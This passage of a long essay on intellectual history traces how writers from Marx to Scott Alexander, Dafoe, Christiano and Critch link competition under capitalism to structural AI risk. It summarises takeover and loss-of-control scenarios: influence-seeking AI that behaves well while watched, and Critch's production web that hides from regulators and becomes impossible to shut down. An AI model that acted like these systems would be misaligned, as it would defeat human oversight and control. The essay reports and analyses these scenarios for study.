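He also took from Singer the idea that Marx did not believe in human nature, and so expected people to stop wanting more than their share once capitalism was gone. A reader, David Moss, quoted manuscripts from 1844 in which Marx calls man a natural being with instincts and bodily needs. *Capital* supports Moss, since Marx distinguishes there between "human nature in general" and human nature "as modified in each historical epoch". On this view, greed can vary from one society to another, while basic needs such as food remain constant.

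### Did Marx refuse to plan?

Alexander had assumed that Marx's sketchy remarks about communism were like the spaceships he himself had "invented" when he was about seven, by drawing them and labelling one part "engine goes here". After reading Singer, he concluded that Marx had opposed planning on principle and trusted history to take care of the details. He compared this to destroying civilisation's institutions in the hope that a "giant planet-sized ghost" would sort everything out. He later said that the ghost was a joke, and that faith in the free market also seemed a little ghostly to him.

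The charge is partly true. In 1873, Marx mocked a reviewer who wanted him to write recipes for "the cook-shops of the future". Earlier socialists had written plenty of them. Shalizi, in *The Red Monday Efficient Allocation Blues*, calls the plans of writers such as Charles Fourier specific and implausible. Fourier, for example, expected the sea to turn into a kind of lemonade. Marx also had a theoretical reason for not writing such plans. As the economics blog EconoSpeak (2019) puts it, he thought that "the new society will be the product of the old", and later Marxists studied the management methods of capitalist firms for that reason.

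Viliam Búr, another of Alexander's readers, defended Marx's refusal with an analogy. A reformer proposes to let the market set prices that the government now sets, and a minister asks him for a list of market prices to decree. The reformer should refuse, because the minister has missed the point. Likewise, Marx should not decide in advance what workers will choose. But the reformer could still describe the contracts and courts that a market needs, and Marx could have described how workers would make decisions and settle disputes.

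To some extent Marx did. In *The Civil War in France* (1871), he praised the Paris Commune for letting voters recall their delegates and for paying officials no more than a worker's wage. He went further in the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his notes on a draft party programme, which he sent to German socialists in 1875. Engels published the notes after Marx's death.

There Marx describes a first phase of communism. Society sets aside part of what it produces to replace worn-out machinery, expand production and insure against accidents. It sets aside more for administration, schools, health care and people who cannot work. Each worker receives a certificate for the labour he has contributed, less these deductions, and exchanges it for goods that took the same amount of labour to make. If the deductions come to 40%, someone who works 40 hours can get goods that took 24 hours to make.

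This at least partly answers Alexander's question about people who want more than their share, because in the first phase they have to work for it. Marx criticises the result as unfair, since a worker with several children gets no more than a single worker for the same work. But he considers such defects unavoidable in a society that has just emerged from capitalism. He expects everyone to receive what they need only in a later phase, when goods are abundant and people want to work for the sake of the work itself. Alexander's objection applies much better to that phase.

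Marx's account of the first phase also has gaps. He says that the certificates must reflect how long or how intensely people work, but he doesn't say who will measure this, so a worker who idles through his shift may be paid the same as everyone else. He gives no method for deciding how much bread or steel to make. He asks what will become of the state under communism and leaves the answer to science. He left out most of what a planning office would need to know, though it is too strong to say that he refused to plan.

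Another reader, Deiseach, turned the ghost joke against Alexander's own circle. She thought people who wanted to build an artificial intelligence and let it run society were also trusting a planet-sized ghost. Alexander replied that he believed "the exact opposite". He said new technology would come whether people liked it or not, so they had to work very hard on ways to control it. This fairly answers the charge of complacency, but Alexander still explains as little about how his Gardener would work as Marx did about the later phase of communism.

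### The planners and Moloch

Alexander next read *Red Plenty*, the English writer Francis Spufford's mix of history and fiction about Soviet economic planning. He wanted to know how communism was supposed to work in practice, and he reviewed the book on 24 September 2014. He had already intended to read it before he read Singer, because he had seen a blog quote a passage from it about Marx.

In the passage, Spufford describes Marx's nightmare of a society that produces things only to exchange them. In this nightmare, share prices open and close factories as if the prices were alive, while the workers become mechanisms. Spufford calls this "a kind of zombie dance". Alexander told readers of Slate Star Codex that he collected "poetic allegories for coordination problems", and he evidently counted this as one. So he knew this image, and knew it was attributed to Marx, before he opened Singer's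 book. He does not say whether he had seen it before he wrote about Moloch.

Soviet planners hoped to end the waste of competition by spending nothing on advertising, sharing every invention and reinvesting the profits that capitalists spent on yachts. Alexander found these arguments persuasive. He thought *Red Plenty* traced the planners' failure mainly to how they allocated supplies.

One of Spufford's stories, which may be invented, is about a factory whose machine can make 100,000 tyres a year. The planners demand 150,000 by mistake. The managers are afraid to correct them, so they wreck the machine and report an accident, hoping to receive a newer model that can make 150,000. But the company that builds the machines has cancelled the newer model, because the planners measure the company's output in kilograms and the newer model weighs less. The factory gets another of the old model,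 which can still make only 100,000 tyres a year.

Alexander concluded that Moloch had done "some weird judo move" on the people trying to destroy him and become stronger than ever. The Soviets had feared an economy that people served, and they built one in which people went to prison for missing targets for goods nobody wanted. But the tyre managers lie because they are afraid of their superiors. They have no competitor to beat, so they are not in a multipolar trap like the fish farmers'.

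The story also counts against Alexander's own solution. In the Moloch essay, he had argued that someone who could see and command everyone could easily fix most traps. The planners could command the factories but could not see what happened in them, because the managers had good reasons to hide it. Alexander was interested in the Ukrainian scientist Victor Glushkov, whose computerised plan would have taken a hundred million years to calculate on 1960 computers. Alexander estimated that faster computers had since cut this to three years. But even an instant calculation would have relied on the managers' false report of an accident.

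Alexander remarked in the review that the people he knew who most identified as rationalists were also the most likely to be libertarians. He was describing his acquaintances rather than citing a survey, but the remark fits the readers for whom he had invented the fish farms. He also admitted that the book had made him realise he was "super attracted to Communism". Since he was willing to publish that, he was probably not leaving Marx out for fear of being called a communist. He still preferred the planners to Marx, because they had at least acknowledged that the problem existed.

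### A socialism of shareholders

One reader of the Singer review had recommended the analytical Marxists, including Roemer and Elster. On 23 October, Alexander reviewed Roemer's *A Future for Socialism* (1994), which proposes that the government take over large companies and give every citizen an equal number of coupons to exchange for shares. People could trade shares for other shares but not sell them for money, so the rich could not buy up the shares of the poor.

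In *Harnessing the Market*, Gray quotes Roemer's view that socialism is "best thought of as a kind of egalitarianism" rather than as a particular form of property. Roemer wanted to keep markets and blamed the Soviet failure on their abolition.

In Alexander's reading, Roemer cared most about controlling harms such as pollution, which he blamed on concentrated ownership. Suppose burning fossil fuel earns $1 trillion in profit and does $10 trillion in damage, spread evenly over 300 million people. An investor who receives a thousandth of the profit gains $1 billion and suffers about $33,000 of the damage, so he wants more fuel burned. If everyone owned an equal share of the companies, each person would gain about $3,300 and lose about $33,000, and they would all want the burning to stop.

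This combines the two theories Alexander had been comparing. It is a problem of shared costs, like the one on the lake, but it persists because a class of owners benefits from it. Alexander called it "a really pretty idea" on Slate Star Codex but did not believe it. He thought companies, not rich individuals, did most of the lobbying, and that millions of small shareholders would be even worse than a few large ones at organising against their managers. People might also trade their coupons until a small group held most of the shares in a harmful company, and that group would still gain from the harm.

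He also worried about practical matters, such as what would happen to someone who founded a company like Google after the reform. Roemer expected the scheme to pay each citizen only $500 to $1,000 a year. Alexander used more recent profits to estimate roughly $6,000, but still thought the scheme "a lot of work for not necessarily very much gain". Some socialists liked it even less. Hahnel wrote in *A Future for Socialism*, his review of the book of the same name, that if Roemer's model were all that remained of socialism, then "socialism should be dead".

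Alexander was nevertheless grateful to have read the book, which shows he was willing to learn from a socialist, at least one who wrote like an economist. He liked that Roemer began by explaining what capitalism does well and took people as they are. He most valued Roemer's account of the joint-stock company, which he came to see as a partial solution to the problem of getting managers to work in the owners' interest, a problem the Soviets had solved poorly.

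### Later readers

Alexander's view of Marx still circulated on LessWrong years later. Under a post about Marx and automation, one commenter complained that the site had an "allergy" to every category Marx belongs to, and listed armchair philosophers, socialist theorists and idols of the humanities. Only one of these categories is political, so the remark fits an explanation based on disciplinary distance as well as one based on political coding. Another commenter replied with Alexander's paragraph about Marx's refusal to plan. People who had never read Marx could therefore pick up a criticism of him from a review of an introduction to his work, although the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* contradicts part of that criticism.

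In May 2021, on the blog that replaced Slate Star Codex, Alexander reviewed *A Brief History of Neoliberalism* by David Harvey, a British geographer and one of the best-known living Marxists. Harvey argues that the rich used the economic crises of the 1970s to take back power from workers. Alexander called him "an extreme conflict theorist", someone who explains politics as a fight between groups rather than an attempt to solve a shared problem. When Harvey describes how bankers pushed New York to the edge of bankruptcy in 1975, for instance, Alexander wants to know how the city got so deeply into debt.

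Harvey's evidence includes the growth of business lobbying. The American Chamber of Commerce grew from about 60,000 member firms in 1972 to more than 250,000 ten years later. The Business Roundtable, an organisation of chief executives, was founded in 1972, and the corporations involved were spending close to $900 million a year on politics. Alexander answered that businesses naturally lobby against policies they dislike. But his own argument against Roemer implies that each firm should have left the expense to the others. If so many paid anyway, capitalists had solved a coordination problem of their own, and Alexander did not ask how they had done it.

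Several readers of Astral Codex Ten, the new blog, were disappointed by the review. One said that Alexander usually tried hard to understand authors he disagreed with but had not done so with Harvey, and doubted he had the background to write it. Another had tried to read *Capital* and felt that Marx was practically speaking a different language.

A third explained that, for Harvey, capitalism has built-in contradictions, so the way out of one crisis prepares the next. A sceptic replied that the same is true of humanity, since no society has ever been free of crises, and asked what evidence would show that capitalism in particular was the cause. Marx would have answered that earlier societies starved because they had too little, and that only capitalism has crises caused by producing too much. This distinguishes one kind of crisis, but the tyre factory suggests that people can also lose control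 of an economy that has no capitalists.

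## Structural risk becomes a category in AI research (2015–2021)

While Alexander was reviewing Singer and Roemer on his blog, the political scientist Allan Dafoe was working on a related question. Dafoe's article "On Technological Determinism" came out in *Science, Technology & Human Values* in 2015. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society as it does so. Scholars mostly used the term to dismiss one another's work, but Dafoe wanted to defend part of the view. He later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and then joined Google DeepMind, so his article is one of the few direct links between academic social theory and the AI safety field.

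### Competition chooses the technology

Dafoe had started a doctorate at Cornell University in a department known for the opposite position. Its scholars were social constructivists, who study in detail how people argued over a technology and what they might have built instead. Dafoe told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that scholars there told him nobody serious held the view he wanted to study.

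Dafoe replied that the two sides were looking at different scales. A historian who studies one workshop for one year sees people making choices, while one who compares civilisations over a thousand years sees transport getting faster and buildings getting taller, whatever anyone chose. Dafoe compared this to a science of waves. Researchers who study wind and thrown stones may laugh at a colleague who thinks the moon moves the sea but can't explain how, even though he is right about the tides.

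Dafoe proposed military and economic competition as the cause of the long-run patterns. People can live as they like as long as they have the resources and their neighbours leave them alone. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. He answered the old saying that technology merely opens a door by adding that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

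Dafoe's main example was Japan. For more than two centuries its rulers kept out most foreigners and, in his telling, let the country lose the skill of making guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Within about fifteen years Japan had a new government that set out to copy Western industry. Historians dispute how far Japan ever gave up its guns, but the example still shows that Japan could follow its own course only until a stronger power objected.

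Anyone who studied this debate would have come across Marx. Dafoe's article cites two standard works on it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits Karl Marx with launching the modern debate. Heilbroner, in *Do Machines Make History?*, opens with a sentence from *The Poverty of Philosophy*, in which Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you "society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. (Smith's co-editor was a historian named Leo Marx, so anyone who searches reference lists for the surname alone will get false matches.)

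Dafoe's mechanism also fills the gap that Elster found in Cohen's defence of Marx's theory of history. Competition between societies could explain why useful institutions survive, because a country whose institutions hold back its industry risks defeat by a neighbour whose institutions do not. "International Competition in Historical Materialism" (1990), by the philosopher Christopher Bertram, proposed this twenty-five years before Dafoe's article.

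The two accounts still differ in scope. Marx's coercive laws of competition act on the owners of capital in capitalist societies, while Dafoe's selection acts on whole ways of life and has done so for as long as groups have fought over resources. If Dafoe is right, abolishing private ownership would not end the pressure, because a socialist country would still have to compete with other countries.

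### Between accident and misuse

Four years later, Dafoe brought the idea to policymakers in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), published on Lawfare, a website on law and national security. At the time, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person does harm with it. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which looks further back, at the incentives and circumstances under which people made their decisions.

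They illustrated it with the railways of 1914, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. On one interpretation of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which pushed governments into a war that many entered out of fear.

The article also contains a test for structural risk, which is whether the danger would fall if one agent changed, for example if an engineer became more careful or a criminal lost access to a weapon. If the risk is structural, the danger stays about the same. Suppose twenty companies each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous product this year. The chance that at least one does is 88%, and it only falls to 86% if one company becomes perfectly careful. Competition can make this worse, because when one company holds back, its rivals have more to gain from releasing a product.

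Their most detailed case is the crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

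This resembles the position of Marx's potters, but the case fits the article's test less well than the railways do. The chief executive alone might have lowered the risk considerably by promising to keep the unit open. He had investors and competitors of his own, so the promise could have hurt him, but nothing in the story shows that he couldn't have made it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended regulation within countries and new norms between them. They admitted that the norms would be much harder to establish because no authority stands above states, but they took hope from past agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They reasoned that a structural risk threatens everyone involved, so everyone gains from reducing it. Marx's account of the Factory Acts centres on a fight between classes over the working day rather than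 on a common interest of this kind.

### What the difference between the two articles can show

A reader who suspects that researchers leave Marx out to suit their audience might point out that Dafoe's academic article drew on a literature that starts with Marx, while his Lawfare article, written for officials, does not mention Marx.

However, the Lawfare article names no other social theorist either. It is a short policy piece with a second author and links instead of a bibliography, so the difference has several ordinary explanations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also asked social scientists and historians to join the discussion of AI, because these scholars study how bad outcomes arise without anyone intending them. They probably would not have invited the people most likely to bring up Marx if they had wanted to keep him away from officials.

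The 2025 interview is a better comparison, since Dafoe had plenty of time and was talking about his old subject. He named Langdon Winner, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul as earlier scholars who had treated technology as a power in its own right, and placed them between the 1960s and the 1980s. He left out Marx, whom all three had read. Ellul taught courses on Marx's thought for decades.

Dafoe mentioned capitalism once. He said people who fear competition may absorb its demands so fully that an observer sees only their beliefs and not the threat. The observer could "equally say" that an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness drives them. He regarded this as a difficulty for his method. A government that modernises because it fears invasion may behave just like one that believes in progress.

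None of this explains why he left Marx out. He was speaking from memory about writers who had described technology as autonomous, and Winner is a more obvious example than Marx. But ignorance is an unlikely explanation in his case, because the works he cited in 2015 included Marx's sentence.

### Failure without a takeover

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, came to the subject from machine learning. His post "What Failure Looks Like" (March 2019) became one of the most widely read in the field. It described two ways things could go wrong slowly. He thought they would probably not go wrong through a sudden coup by one powerful machine.

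He called one of them "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly. A program can try thousands of messages and learn which ones persuade a man to vote for a candidate. It cannot learn in the same way to help him decide whether he should, because nobody can quickly measure whether it has helped. As such programs improve, pursuing measurable goals does less to achieve the ones people care about. The police reduce reported crimes without preventing crime, and companies raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators.

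For a while, people would notice some of these failures and correct them by choosing better measures or passing new rules. Christiano expected the corrections to fall behind, until human reasoning could no longer compete with manipulation that kept improving by trial and error. There might be no single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

His other path, "going out with a bang", involves programs that seek influence. Training favours whatever performs well, and a program that seeks influence has a reason to perform well while people are watching. If many such programs run the economy, a war or natural disaster could set off failures in all of them at once, and people might never recover control.

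Christiano comes closest to Marx's subject when he describes the investors in the first path. They own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world. As their wealth grows on paper, their advisers persuade them that they are succeeding, but they have less and less control over anything real. Marx's capitalist, as capital personified, also serves a process he did not choose, but he receives the surplus, which Christiano's investors may be losing.

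The cause is different too. Christiano's main mechanism is the gap between a measure and what it stands for, and it would operate even without competitors, as in a monopoly or a government office. His scenario resembles the potters less than it does the Soviet tyre factory, whose suppliers chose the heavier machine because planners counted kilograms.

In this case, people in the field did look to social science, and the early debate about the post drew on economics. Robin Hanson replied on his blog that economists had long studied principals and the agents they hire to act for them, and that he knew of no reason in that work to expect disaster when the agents became smarter. In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature for LessWrong and found it less useful than Hanson had suggested, because its models seldom deal with agents who are much more intelligent than their employers.

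In "My views on 'doom'" (2023), Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, so much of his concern was about outcomes other than a takeover. He warned readers that such figures were unstable.

### Economic displacement as type 2b

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, published in June 2020, included economic displacement in a technical research agenda (Critch and Krueger, 2020). Andrew Critch worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and David Krueger at MILA, an AI institute in Montreal. They examined how each of twenty-nine areas of computer science might reduce the risk of human extinction.

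Their central term is prepotent AI, meaning technology that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once somebody had deployed it. It need not be as intelligent as a person. They then sorted the dangers into two tiers. The first contains the ways in which someone might deploy a prepotent system with bad aims, for instance because nobody had recognised how powerful it was. The second contains hazardous social conditions that make such an event more likely, and has four types:

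- 2a, unsafe development races
- 2b, economic displacement of humans
- 2c, human enfeeblement
- 2d, impaired discussion of AI's existential safety

Displacement affects people's control as well as their income, because people whose work nobody needs lose the bargaining power that Marx's workers had. In the second tier, displacement is treated as a condition that leaves people less able to deal with other dangers, whereas Critch would soon describe it as a path to extinction in itself.

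Critch and Krueger's report is useful evidence because they were open about their audience. They wrote mainly for AI researchers, and they chose extinction over broader catastrophes because it was concrete and readers would agree that it was bad. They also thought that the association with science fiction had put some academics off the subject. They were considering how readers would react, but the embarrassing association they had in mind was with killer robots rather than with Marx.

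To explain why people might fail to prevent extinction, they quoted Jason Matheny, who in 2007 had called extinction risks "market failures" because an individual gains nothing noticeable from paying to reduce them. This is the free-rider problem that Olson described, so an author who had learned it from economics did not need to cite *Capital* for it.

### The production web

Critch told the displacement story in full on 31 March 2021, in the LessWrong post "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)". The title is a response to Christiano's, and "multipolar" means that many systems are involved and none takes over.

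In his main version, researchers publish a new method for combining language and planning. Several competing companies use it to build software that helps managers, and the managers soon find that the software can do nearly all their work. It spreads through almost every industry and replaces staff at every level, including chief executives. Companies that hesitate fall behind.

The automated companies negotiate faster than people can, so they increasingly trade with one another. Mining, construction, power and manufacturing companies form what Critch called a production web, which can keep running without outside supplies. Loosely speaking, each company aims to maximise production in its own industry, but its actual aims are encoded in a large neural network that nobody can interpret and that was trained years earlier to favour whatever made businesses productive.

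At first people benefit, because the web sells them excellent goods at very low prices. This is also why they fail to stop it. The main test in American competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and they are not. The companies then stop using ordinary money because it is too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everybody understands, the web is too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs for anyone to shut it down. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

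Alexander had sketched an economy of this kind in "Ascended Economy?" (2016), in which companies without human workers, investors or customers keep trading with one another. He said that Nick Land had inspired the essay, though he was unsure he had understood Land correctly. Despite the similarity, Critch may not have drawn on the essay. Critch credited Thomas Krendl Gilbert, an interdisciplinary doctoral student at Berkeley, with comments and with input on the concept in his title.

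### Processes that outlast their participants

A robust agent-agnostic process is "agent-agnostic" because its steps do not depend on who performs them, and "robust" because others step in when someone drops out. If the first company in the story had refused to automate its management, a competitor would have done it a little later. Critch concluded that researchers who study only how to make one system obey one person could succeed completely and humanity could still lose control of the world to such a process.

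*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, is based mostly on the Lawfare article and connects it with Critch's work. A footnote calls one of the article's ideas "essentially the same" as Critch's process. Researchers working from political science and from mathematics had arrived at nearly the same concept within two years.

Marx reached the same conclusion as Critch. In his account, capital loses nothing when another owner replaces one who stops reinvesting. Both tell the reader to look at the process and to expect little from persuading a participant to behave better.

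Critch's concept is more general, and so less informative. It could cover an arms race or a bank run. To know where such a process is heading, we also need to know what drives it. Marx explained this for capital with M–C–M′, the circuit that turns money into more money, but his formula is hard to apply to the production web. The web employs no workers, so in Marx's theory it produces no surplus-value, and it eventually stops using money in the usual sense. A strict follower of Marx would have to say that the web had stopped being capital at some point, although the machines were still running and the companies still traded. Citing Marx for this scenario would have required an explanation, which lends some support to the view that he was left out because of theoretical differences.

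Christiano disputed the scenario at length in the comments because to him it seemed like a failure to align the individual systems. He argued that software that served a company's board would warn the members that their company was destroying the air they breathed, and that they could use similar software to reach agreements with other companies. Critch thought that serving each company's board would not settle what all the companies did together.

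Christiano also doubted that people would lose out to competitors by looking after themselves, because those who spend a little of their wealth fall behind very slowly. Suppose one of the clothmakers who earned 10% a round reinvests 99% of his profit and another reinvests 95%. After 98 rounds the first has multiplied his capital about 10,400 times and the second about 7,300 times. The second has spent five times as large a share of his profit on himself and still has 70% as much capital as the first. He could easily pay for a new method of making cloth.

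This is a strong answer to the claim that competition must eliminate everything people value, and it applies to Marx's owners as much as to Alexander's rats. But it protects only people who own something. Someone who loses the wages they lived on has no profit to divide and would depend on the owners' generosity or on taxes, which Christiano mentioned as a further reason for optimism. The calculation also assumes that the owner still controls his capital, which Critch's board members no longer do.

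Researchers have continued to use the category. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) list systemic risks alongside misuse and misalignment, and define systemic risks as threats that "no single actor intended". They include the production web as one of two scenarios in an appendix. Dafoe returned to the subject of competition in "Anarchy as Architect" (2024), a paper with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel on how competition shapes the internal structure of states.

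In a 2024 post about why he had gone into AI for health care, Critch argued that an economy might gradually replace the industries that serve human needs with industries that do not, and that building up the ones that keep people healthy could slow this down. He was trying to keep large parts of the economy dependent on living people as patients, whereas Marx had counted on capital's need for workers.

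## Writers who compared capital with AI, and the replies they received (2010–2026)

By the time Critch described his production web in 2021, writers outside AI safety had been saying for a decade that people already lived under something like it. They included science fiction authors and social scientists as well as Marxists. They published in popular magazines and on widely read blogs, and Scott Alexander answered one of them at length, so AI safety researchers had plenty of chances to see the comparison.

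### A singularity in the past

Some technologists expect a Singularity, a time when machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued that the industrial revolution was the Singularity, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He found all the expected signs in the nineteenth century. Technology had grown exponentially, even geniuses had failed to predict where it would lead, and people had created vast, inhuman systems that process information and control what people do. He meant markets and modern bureaucracies, which keep expanding and have no regard for the men and women who make them up.

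Shalizi wrote of these systems' "drive" to expand because "purpose" would have suggested a mind. He described them as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating".

Shalizi does not name Marx in the post. He took the phrase "the coldest of all cold monsters" from Nietzsche, who was writing about the state. He filed the post under "The Great Transformation", the title of Karl Polanyi's 1944 book on the rise of the market economy. His description also fits a socialist government, because he included public bureaucracies.

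Two years later Shalizi did name Marx, in an essay for an online seminar about *Red Plenty*. He repeated Spufford's passage about the zombie dance and wrote that there was "a fundamental level at which Marx's nightmare vision is right". People made the market, but each of them faces it as an alien force. He thought Marx had not sufficiently appreciated that people face every large structure this way, even a democracy where they can vote. The explanation from theoretical difference predicts statements like this one, but Shalizi did not belong to the AI safety field and criticized people who expected a Singularity.

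In June 2023 Shalizi returned to the argument in The Economist with the political scientist Henry Farrell. Programmers had started to compare large language models to the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebels against the masters it was made to serve. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people had lived among shoggoths for centuries, in the form of markets, bureaucracies and even elections. Each of these turns the knowledge of millions of people into a summary that others can use. A company that makes car batteries needs to know the price of lithium, for example, but not how anyone refines it.

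Farrell and Shalizi took this account of prices from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and a similar account of bureaucracies from the anthropologist James Scott. Hayek admired prices for sparing buyers the details. Farrell and Shalizi didn't bring in Marx, who had noticed the same property but complained that it hides the people who do the work.

### Corporations as slow AIs

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the American science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries, which might keep improving itself until it covered the whole earth in strawberry fields. Chiang suggested that technologists find this plausible because they work for companies that behave similarly. Start-ups also try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors. He thought the idea of superintelligence was so vague that it could equally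 describe a kindly genie or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. In his view, people in Silicon Valley were describing themselves when they imagined it as a ruthless competitor.

His second argument was about insight, by which he meant the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. Most adults can do this, so he found it odd that a machine cleverer than any human could not. He then realised that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism does not reward them for using it, and they learn under it to replace their own judgment of what is good with "whatever the market decides".

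This is close to Marx's description of the owner as capital personified, but Chiang drew a milder conclusion. He wanted companies to have the kind of wake-up call that makes people reconsider their lives, and "not to abandon capitalism completely, just to rethink the way they practice it". If only one company did so, Marx would have expected it to lose its business to competitors.

Chiang does not name Marx in the essay, but he mentions the American Marxist critic Fredric Jameson, who popularised the saying that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. Salon (2017) republished an article that opened with Jameson's line and discussed the essay, so at least some readers saw the comparison alongside a line associated with a Marxist critic.

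Later the same month, the British novelist Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations were very old and very slow AIs. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year the British government let anyone register a company for a fee. Until then, founders had needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. The law treats a company as a person, and a company can replace anyone who works for it, including its chief executive, much as a body replaces its cells.

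A company may exist to make beer or electric cars, but without revenue it will go bankrupt or be taken over by a bigger company. Stross compared revenue to breathing, and thought the need for it made every company a version of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which turns everything it can reach into paper clips. His largest example was the car industry and the oil companies, road builders and insurers that depend on it. Road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, which he regarded as a side effect of the push to sell cars.

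Stross also used the car industry as an example of how governments can control companies. He noted that cars in the 1950s did not have seat belts as standard, and that today's cars are much safer because governments required it. He doubted that regulation would work as well in future, because regulators often come from the industries they regulate and the law is slow. The European Union's rule about cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, arrived in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people.

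When an audience member asked Stross whether he meant that corporations were literally AIs, he answered, "Almost literally." He compared a company to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. Searle used it to argue that a computer could produce the right answers without understanding them. Stross thought it made little difference whether people or software followed the rules. But the comparison fits a claims department better than a board of directors, whose members can change the rules.

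Stross does not name Marx either, although his point about revenue resembles what Marx called the coercive laws of competition. Boing Boing's report on the talk (2017) said that Stross, Chiang and the post's author all shared the "slow AIs" view, and that tech billionaires were projecting their fears of "the businesses they nominally command" onto computers. Marx also thought that competition limited capitalists' control over their own businesses.

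Stross's figures point to an advantage of Marx's concept. He said that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s but now lasts less than 20, mostly because companies buy one another. If companies are the AIs, then the AIs are becoming more fragile. In Marx's account, the process of turning money into more money persists as companies disappear, and it may grow faster when one company buys another.

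### Alexander's answer to Chiang

Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted the comparison but rejected Chiang's conclusion. He said he would have drawn from it the more general idea of an optimisation process, which keeps pushing towards a single goal. Evolution does this for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability. Everyone at Facebook knows that people value their offline friendships, for instance, but the company has no incentive to act on this. A future superintelligence might be in a similar position.

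Alexander then objected that a resemblance between two things is not evidence that one of them will never exist. Fusion power plants would work much as stars do, but that doesn't mean engineers can't build one. He also disliked the charge that Silicon Valley was projecting its own faults onto machines. As a psychiatrist, he had seen amateur therapists use projection to explain away a patient's real problem. In his example, a woman says that her husband hates their children, and the therapist decides that she is the one who hates them, when in fact the husband is abusing them. Alexander parodied the method by tracing the idea of black holes to Einstein, whom he cast as a superstar who sucked up money that should have gone to the humanities.

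Alexander also objected that the theory had come from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. Silicon Valley became interested later, so its habits could not explain where the idea came from.

Two days later, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2018), in *Two excellent contemporary writers*, praised Chiang's and Alexander's other work but called Chiang's conclusion a non sequitur. As Häggström summarized the argument, capitalism exists and superintelligence does not, so only capitalism is dangerous. He said he had nothing to add to Alexander's reply.

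Several of Alexander's commenters thought he had misread Chiang's essay, which they said was really about capitalism. One suggested that everybody be friends and worry about both dangers. The commenters were right about the emphasis, but Chiang had also dismissed the danger from AI. He wrote that the doomsayers were probably sincere but that their fears did not have to reflect a real threat. His later remarks confirm this. *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes him telling the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. He told Perrigo, a reporter for Time, that a computer that makes itself superintelligent was a good idea for a story, but that it was jarring to hear people discuss it as a real prospect.

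Alexander showed that the likeness between capital and AI does not explain away the fear of AI, but the first commenter complained that he had given no reason to share that fear. Chiang's own essay supplies part of a reason. He expected a truly intelligent machine to ask whether it was wise to cover the planet in strawberries. Yet he describes a corporation as full of people who can ask such questions, and says it carries on because they have no incentive to act on the answers. If the intelligence of the people inside a corporation does not correct its goal, we cannot rely on a machine's intelligence to correct the goal it has been given.

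Another commenter answered the argument from vagueness by saying that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it would be strange to assume that people could live safely with most of them.

Comparing companies with AI tells us much less about whether people could stop a dangerous machine. Companies need employees and customers, and governments have broken up some of the largest. Companies also don't become cleverer without limit as they grow. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against about 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. A large company is more like that team than like a machine that plays better than any human. The history of corporations therefore supports the claim that a powerful system can ignore what people value, but not that it would be unstoppable.

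A commenter writing as yodelyak made a more useful connection, arguing that the companies most likely to build a dangerous AI care mostly about money, so a less ruthless economy would also reduce the risk from AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar point about incentives a year later. Chiang moved closer to this view in a 2023 essay for The New Yorker. Schneier (2023), in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, quotes him asking how to keep AI from becoming another McKinsey, the consulting firm that companies hire when they want to cut costs, and so one of "capital's willing executioners". Chiang now treats AI as something that capital uses, so he no longer has to choose which of the two is the real danger.

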